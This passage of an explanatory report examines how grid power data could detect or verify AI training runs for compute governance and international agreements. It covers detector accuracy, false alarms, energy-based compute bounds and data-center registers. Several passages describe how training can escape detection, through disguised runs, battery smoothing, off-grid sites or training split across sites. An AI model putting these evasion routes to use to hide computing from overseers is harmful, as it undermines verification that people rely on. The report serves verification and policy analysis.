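With the threshold set so that 1% of simulated inference sites caused a false alarm, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, even when their frequency wandered widely. A test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose frequency typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. The new detector needed at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. PMUs report often enough, but SCADA does not.

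The simulations favored the detector in some ways. One job accounted for 90% of the peak computing power, and the main tests included no equipment that smoothed the load. A four-second iteration, at 0.25 Hz, would fall below the detector's frequency range, though Kimpson and colleagues say the software could cover lower frequencies by using longer pieces of data. In further simulations, some deliberately disguised runs escaped detection, although disguising them required much more computing.

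False alarms are a bigger problem when the load is neither training nor ordinary inference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five periodic loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program, a power controller and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. They tested three classifiers that had separated training from inference perfectly, and each classifier labeled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

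Better software cannot remove this limit entirely, because any method that uses only power traces will flag two loads equally often if their traces have the same statistical properties. One of the simulated loads performed every calculation of a training step but discarded the result, so it did not improve a model. Its power trace was still the same as that of real training.

These results show that the conclusion depends on which other kinds of load are considered. If 20% of sites train AI, a positive result from a detector with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises the probability that a site trains AI to 96%. But if one in 20 of the other sites has a cycle that the detector mistakes for training 97% of the time, that probability falls to 81%.

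### Power monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods for finding unauthorized data centers or training runs. A government could obtain grid data through espionage or install its own measuring devices, then use a site's energy consumption to estimate how much computing the site had done. Wasil and colleagues warned that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations.

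Power monitoring has since become a common proposal for finding hidden computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, and five included it for this purpose. Four included measurements outside the chips to check what known facilities were doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a search for hidden sites in which an analyst looks through utility records for high, continuous demand that changes little between day and night, rather than for oscillations. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, but so do many other customers, including paper mills, chemical plants and computer-chip factories. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined estimated capacity of more than 10 GW. A repeating swing of several megawatts could help distinguish training clusters from steadier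 loads in this group, but ordinary hourly records would not show it.

Converting energy into an amount of computing is also less reliable than the early proposals hoped. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy used per operation, and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's voltage. An outside meter measures none of these, so a small amount of costly computing can use the same energy as a larger amount of cheap computing.

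They then calculated how much undeclared computing could be consistent with a site's total energy use. Based on measurements of A100 GPUs, the worst-case bound was 1.16 times the site's maximum capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because undeclared work may use a faster format. A more specific test still allowed undeclared work equal to at least 41% of capacity. The bound fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, but this required much more than a power meter, including the ability to repeat the declared work under observed conditions.

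A power cycle may suggest that training is happening, but neither the cycle nor the site's total energy use gives a precise measure of the training run's size. This is a problem for rules that limit the total computing used to train a model.

### Are the sites already known?

Krajacic and colleagues argue that locating the source of an oscillation adds little for AI loads because it is already known where the large data centers that run them are. They also say that a data center, unlike a malfunctioning device, cannot simply be disconnected. They therefore prefer to calculate in advance where load swings would do the most harm and to limit them there.

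David Ball, a senior vice president at American Electric Power, raised a different concern at NERC's October 2024 task force meeting. Ball's slides described large data centers that cycle, intentionally or not, and cause an oscillation that operators cannot trace in time. Parts of the grid might then begin to separate from one another. Ball called for a formal register of large loads, listing each one's owner, operator and current business purpose, and for real-time tools to quickly identify the generator or customer causing an oscillation.

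Krajacic and colleagues' argument is strong for planning, because a utility must know a large customer's location to connect it. It is weaker during an oscillation, when several known data centers may be possible sources and operators may have only minutes to choose between them. Ball's register would give engineers a list of sites whose records they could compare, but they would still need to trace the oscillation, because the list would not show which site is causing it.

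People outside the utilities know less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which had located facilities containing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so a government could probably find many more. But even a complete map of data centers would not show which ones were training AI, and a register of each center's business purpose could quickly become outdated.

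### Three uses of grid data

An investigator might use power data to find an unknown site, check a declared one or notice that a site's activity has changed.

| Use | Data needed | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown site | PMU data from a wide area, then local measurements | A region or substation deserves investigation | The signal may be weak, and many loads may fit |
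| Checking a declared site | A trusted meter at the site's connection | The site has a training-like power cycle | Other computing can look the same, and smoothing can hide training |
| Noticing a change | Months of records from the same site | Something changed at a particular time | Ordinary changes may be frequent |

Finding an unknown site is the hardest of these tasks. A training job on 10,000 H100s might make a site's power swing by about 6.7 MW. Under the conditions of the 2019 Florida oscillation, that would change power flows in New England by only about 1.2 MW, below the 2 MW reporting level of ESAMS, the Eastern monitoring system. A favorable resonance could make the signal much larger, but investigators could not rely on one. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power data with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual power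 demand.

A site that generates its own electricity and has no grid connection would produce no grid oscillation. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that when training is spread over several sites, a regulator who finds one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. In both cases, the lack of a large oscillation is poor evidence that no large training run is under way.

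Checking a declared site is more promising because an inspector can choose where to put the meter. If the owner says the site serves only live inference, a persistent training-like cycle would justify asking for job records or an inspection. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for this situation. They suggest keeping a list of the regular oscillations that each facility's equipment produces, so that inspectors do not mistake them for training. Making this list would require access to the site. If batteries smooth the load, a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, could still detect the cycle.

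Power data can check an owner's claim that a facility is switched off much more reliably than a claim that it is running inference and not training. Tens of megawatts of unexplained demand would contradict the first claim, whether or not the power was cycling.

An analyst can detect changes by comparing a site with its own history. This avoids some of the differences between facilities and reduces confusion from steady background oscillations. A new 0.3 Hz cycle would be more informative at a site with no slow cycles in the previous six months than at an unfamiliar site. The analyst could also compare the cycle's start date with chip deliveries, maintenance records or notices from the owner.

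But the data center that Mishra and colleagues studied changed its cycle several times in its first year, so an inspector who treated every change as the start of a new training run could have raised several false alarms. Even so, each change gives an inspector a specific date and time to ask the site's owner about.
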